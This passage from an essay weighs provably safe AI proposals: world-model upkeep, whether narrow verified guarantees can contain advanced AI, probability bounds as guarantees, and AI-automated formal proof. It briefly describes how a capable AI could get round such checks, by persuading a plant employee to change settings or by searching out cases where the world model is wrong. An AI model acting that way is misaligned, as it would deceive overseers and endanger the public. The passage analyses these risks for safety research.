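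Keeping the world model up to date is harder. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that does well in tests but later meets drivers who have become more aggressive because they are used to such cars. They say developers should assume that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations. Short-term permits help because the model then has to be right only for a short time. But someone has to revise it before each renewal, and the faster AI changes the world, the more often they will have to do so.

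### Whether narrow specifications are enough

Everyone in this dispute wants some narrow guarantees, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without valid credentials. Guarantees of this kind have a good record. Ammann cites a US defence research programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, one of which was a manned helicopter.

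The two sides disagree about whether many narrow guarantees add up to safety from advanced AI. In the virus scenario, they do only if nearly all the relevant equipment is covered, because terrorists who can find unverified chips, synthesis machines and drones can avoid every check. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore call for a global standard that covers all sufficiently powerful hardware. ARIA's experience is evidence against such a standard arriving soon. Its programme dropped gatekeepers as its main goal partly because openly available models were already in use without them.

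An AI could also manipulate the people who run secure infrastructure. If it can't break into a water plant, it might persuade an employee to log in and change the settings, and the theorem about the login system would still be true. Narrow proofs are worth having because they can block particular routes to disaster, but there is no evidence that they could block enough of them to contain a system much more capable than people.

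### Whether a probability is a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues count a proven limit on the probability of failure as a guarantee. Critics reply that engineers have always called such numbers estimates. The disagreement is partly about words, but a simple formula from the paper shows what is at stake. Suppose a proof shows that an AI is safe in the world model for n steps, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the AI is safe in the real world with probability at least:

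(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1 in 10,000, the AI is at least 90% likely to be safe for 1,000 steps. For 100,000 steps, the guaranteed minimum falls below 0.01%, which is useless.

The formula is mathematics, but the value of ε has to come from measurements or expert judgement. Bridge builders can estimate wind and traffic loads well because these loads don't adapt to a bridge's weak points. An AI that searches for ways to achieve its goal may keep finding the rare situations where the model is wrong, and then past error rates are a poor guide to future ones. It therefore seems reasonable to call a probability a guarantee when people have measured its inputs well and nothing is searching for the exceptions, but advanced AI often fails the second condition.

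Estimates that converge only eventually are weaker still, because a search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever may have covered almost none by the time the system is released. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that a strong guarantee requires at least knowing how much the search has covered so far.

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. The comparison supports requiring numerical bounds more than requiring proofs, since drug companies get their bounds from clinical trials. Regulators would also have to decide how much risk to accept. Even at one failure per million requests, a service that handles a million requests a day would fail about once a day.

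### Whether cheaper proof removes the main obstacle

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two really hard steps were writing the code and proving it correct, and they expected AI to take over both. They have turned out to be largely right. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), a thesis that Tegmark supervised, reports that GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 verification tasks in Lean with up to 50 model calls per task, although every task came with its specification.

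Much work remains even for ordinary software. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* quotes Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind as saying there is "a long distance to go" before the method can cover all the world's software. Signal was also a favourable case because cryptographers had already defined secure messaging precisely, which nobody has done for harmless advice.

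Critics predicted that AI would help with proofs much more than with world models and specifications. The evidence so far supports this prediction, and the programme's director, Ammann, now says something similar. Ammann writes that as verification scales up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. ARIA is therefore funding tools that help people write and examine both.

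AI may help with this part too. The agents that audited CLEVER found flaws in half of its specifications, but they could compare those specifications with clear descriptions of small programming problems. There is no such evidence yet for specifications about people or the physical world. ARIA's work on power grids and supply chains, where engineers can measure whether the model was right, could have supplied some. The first-phase projects will finish, but ARIA has cancelled the phase meant to put such systems to use.
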